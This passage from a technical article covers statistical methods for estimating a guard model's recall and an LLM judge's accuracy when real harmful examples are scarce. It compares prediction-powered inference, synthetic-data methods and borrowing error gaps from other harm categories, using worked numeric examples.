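$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{N}\right]$$

where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. With r = 0.6 and 80 unjudged threats in addition to the 20, the 20 are worth 28. With 20 unjudged threats they are worth 24, and with none they are worth 20. In that last case "judged" and "all" are the same prompts, so the correction is exactly zero. Writing a thousand twins of each threat would not help, because the missing information concerns real threats outside the sample.

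Even where unjudged threats exist, judging them is usually better. At 30 seconds each, 80 responses take 40 minutes to judge, and the team then has 100 judged prompts instead of the equivalent of 28. The method is even less useful for measuring a guard model's recall, because once someone has confirmed that a text is a threat, running the guard model on it takes almost no effort.

Applications in AI evaluation mostly have the opposite problem, with plenty of texts but few human labels. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, checked whether 12 language models' answers to election questions changed with what the models were told about the user. Both people and an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the differences. The paper shows that averaging corrections to the judge's scores across tasks causes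 bias whenever the judge's errors differ between tasks. Shifting or rescaling the scores with data from other tasks does no harm but, in large samples, gains nothing over the version with a tuned λ. Using other tasks to learn a curve that relates the judge's scores to human ones can help, if each task's own labels then correct the result. A team could learn this curve from hate and harassment, but the threats category would still need its own human labels and unlabelled texts.

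*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled set to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. A model exactly at the limit would have a judged failure rate of 30%. A model passes only if its judged rate is below 30% by a margin that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The method detects safe models less often than prediction-powered variants do, but it shows what kinds of errors the judge makes. Feng and colleagues tested it on toxic comments, hate speech and a dataset of safety judgments. It corrects labels, so it does not protect against unrepresentative prompts.

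### General Synthetic-Powered Inference

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no unlabelled real texts and makes no assumptions about the synthetic ones. It runs an ordinary statistical procedure three times: on the real data at the chosen error rate α, on the real data at a slightly higher rate α + ε, and on the real and synthetic data together at rate α. For a hypothesis test, the final result is positive if the first run is positive, or if both the second and third runs are. The chance of a false positive never exceeds α + ε, however bad the synthetic data are.

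Suppose a developer will release a guard model only if a test shows that its recall on threats is above 60%, with α = 5% and ε = 2.5%. With 20 real threats, an exact test requires 17 catches at the 5% level and 16 at the 7.5% level (α + ε). A guard model that catches 17 or more therefore passes, and one that catches 15 or fewer fails. The synthetic threats can change the decision only if the model catches 16.

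If the true recall is 75%, the chance of passing rises from 23% to at most 41%. If it is 60%, the chance of wrongly passing rises from 1.6% to at most 5.1%. The developer could reach the same 41% by running the looser test alone. The synthetic threats are an extra check, which lowers the error rate if they resemble real threats. If they are much easier than real threats, the combined test nearly always passes and the check has no effect.

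The gain for confidence intervals is similarly limited. An interval from this method can be no narrower than the 92.5% confidence interval from the real data, which is about 9% narrower than the 95% interval. Adding four real threats to the sample would narrow the 95% interval by about the same amount.

Bashari and colleagues suggest setting ε to a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half, and ignoring the synthetic data if a test shows that they differ significantly from the real data. With 20 real threats, this test would usually miss a 10-point gap. Looking at the examples can't replace the test. In one experiment, generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked high-quality, but prediction sets calibrated on them alone contained the right label only 60% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Bashari and colleagues also used the method to compare reasoning models on mathematics problems.

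### Learning the gap from other categories

Tan and Zrnic's method needs no real threats because it uses the gap between synthetic and real scores on other tasks. The earlier calculation widened the interval equally in both directions, but their main algorithm keeps the sign of each gap, so it can also shift the interval if synthetic scores tend to be too high.

In a constructed example, harm categories replace the earlier tasks. The earlier guard model catches 95% of explicit texts and 55% of veiled ones. Suppose a generator makes 20% of its texts veiled in every category, so that recall on synthetic examples is always 87%. Across ten well-filled categories, the veiled share of real examples ranges from 15% to 45%, so synthetic recall is anywhere from 2 points too low to 10 points too high. Applying these errors to the 87% for threats gives an interval of 77% to 89%, ignoring sampling error.

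If threats are exchangeable with the other ten categories, the chance that their gap lies outside the observed range is 2/11, or 18%. Reducing this to 5% would take at least 39 categories with real data. But if threats are sparse because people seldom report veiled ones, and 70% of real threats are veiled, the true recall would be 67%, ten points below the bottom of the interval.

Tan and Zrnic stress that their guarantee holds on average over tasks drawn from a common population, not for any particular task. A team that chooses the threats category because it is sparse has not drawn it at random. The main algorithm also assumes that the sizes of the real datasets are exchangeable, which fails when one category has 20 examples and the others have hundreds. A more conservative version drops this assumption but still requires the gaps themselves to be exchangeable.

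Whether borrowing the gap is plausible therefore depends on why the category is sparse. It is more plausible when a product is new or the law prevents collection, because the lack of examples then has little to do with how people phrase the harm. It is least plausible for harms that people disguise. A gap that grows from the most common to the rarest of a team's well-filled categories is a warning sign, although a team with only ten categories could detect only a strong trend.

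Tan and Zrnic also let a team give more weight to similar categories, such as harassment and hate, but this weakens the guarantee. If four categories get equal weight and the rest get none, the guarantee cannot exceed 60%.

The method has worked well in a setting with many similar tasks. Tan and Zrnic tested it on 280,737 comparisons of chatbot responses from Arena, a platform where people vote for the better of two answers. A reward model predicted the votes. Intervals that treated these predictions as real votes contained the real win rate for only 19% of the 73 chatbots. When the reward model's error for each chatbot was learned from the other chatbots, the intervals contained the real win rate for all 73, with a median width of 6.7 points. The chatbots had thousands of votes each and went through the same process, so they were much closer to exchangeable than harm categories are.

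The gap also has to be consistent across tasks for the intervals to be useful. In simulations with 40 earlier tasks, intervals with a 90% coverage target averaged 51 points wide when the gaps had a standard deviation of 10 points, and 26 points wide when the standard deviation was 2.5 points. The 20 real threats alone give a 90% interval about 30 points wide. A team with some real threats can also use the overlap between the real-data interval and the one borrowed from earlier tasks, but then the two error rates add up.

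### Finding real examples or generating more

None of these methods includes a rule for dividing a budget, but the threats example illustrates the trade-off. By the earlier discount formula, with gaps of about 12 points in either direction, going from 80 synthetic threats to 800 adds less information than one real threat. With active learning, finding one more real threat means reading about 265 prompts, which takes between 45 minutes and a little over two hours. After the first hundred or so synthetic examples, a team that wants a better score should spend its money on finding real ones, unless the law prevents the search or there is too little traffic.

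A good classifier can greatly reduce the number of documents people need to read. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, estimated how many of about 1.46 million Swedish police reports from 2022 described hate crimes, which make up only about 0.4% of reports. They read 200 reports, chosen with the same kind of weighted sampling as Pinterest used, in which a classifier's score set each report's chance of selection. They estimated 6,051 hate crimes, with a standard error of 548. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports for the same precision.

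Their classifier was trained on 49,351 confirmed hate crimes. A team with only 20 threats can't match that, but it could train its search classifier on synthetic threats instead. As long as every text has some chance of being selected, unrealistic training examples would make the estimated number of threats less precise without biasing it.

The sample will still usually miss real threats that the classifier scores near zero. Waldetoft and colleagues had a similar problem when they instead took 100 reports at random from those the classifier had rejected. They found no hate crimes among them, so the usual formula gave this group a variance of zero. The estimated total was 4,618 with a standard error of 263, which they consider too small. A classifier trained on explicit synthetic threats could likewise make veiled ones seem absent, so the team needs to reserve a good part of its reading time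 for texts with low scores.
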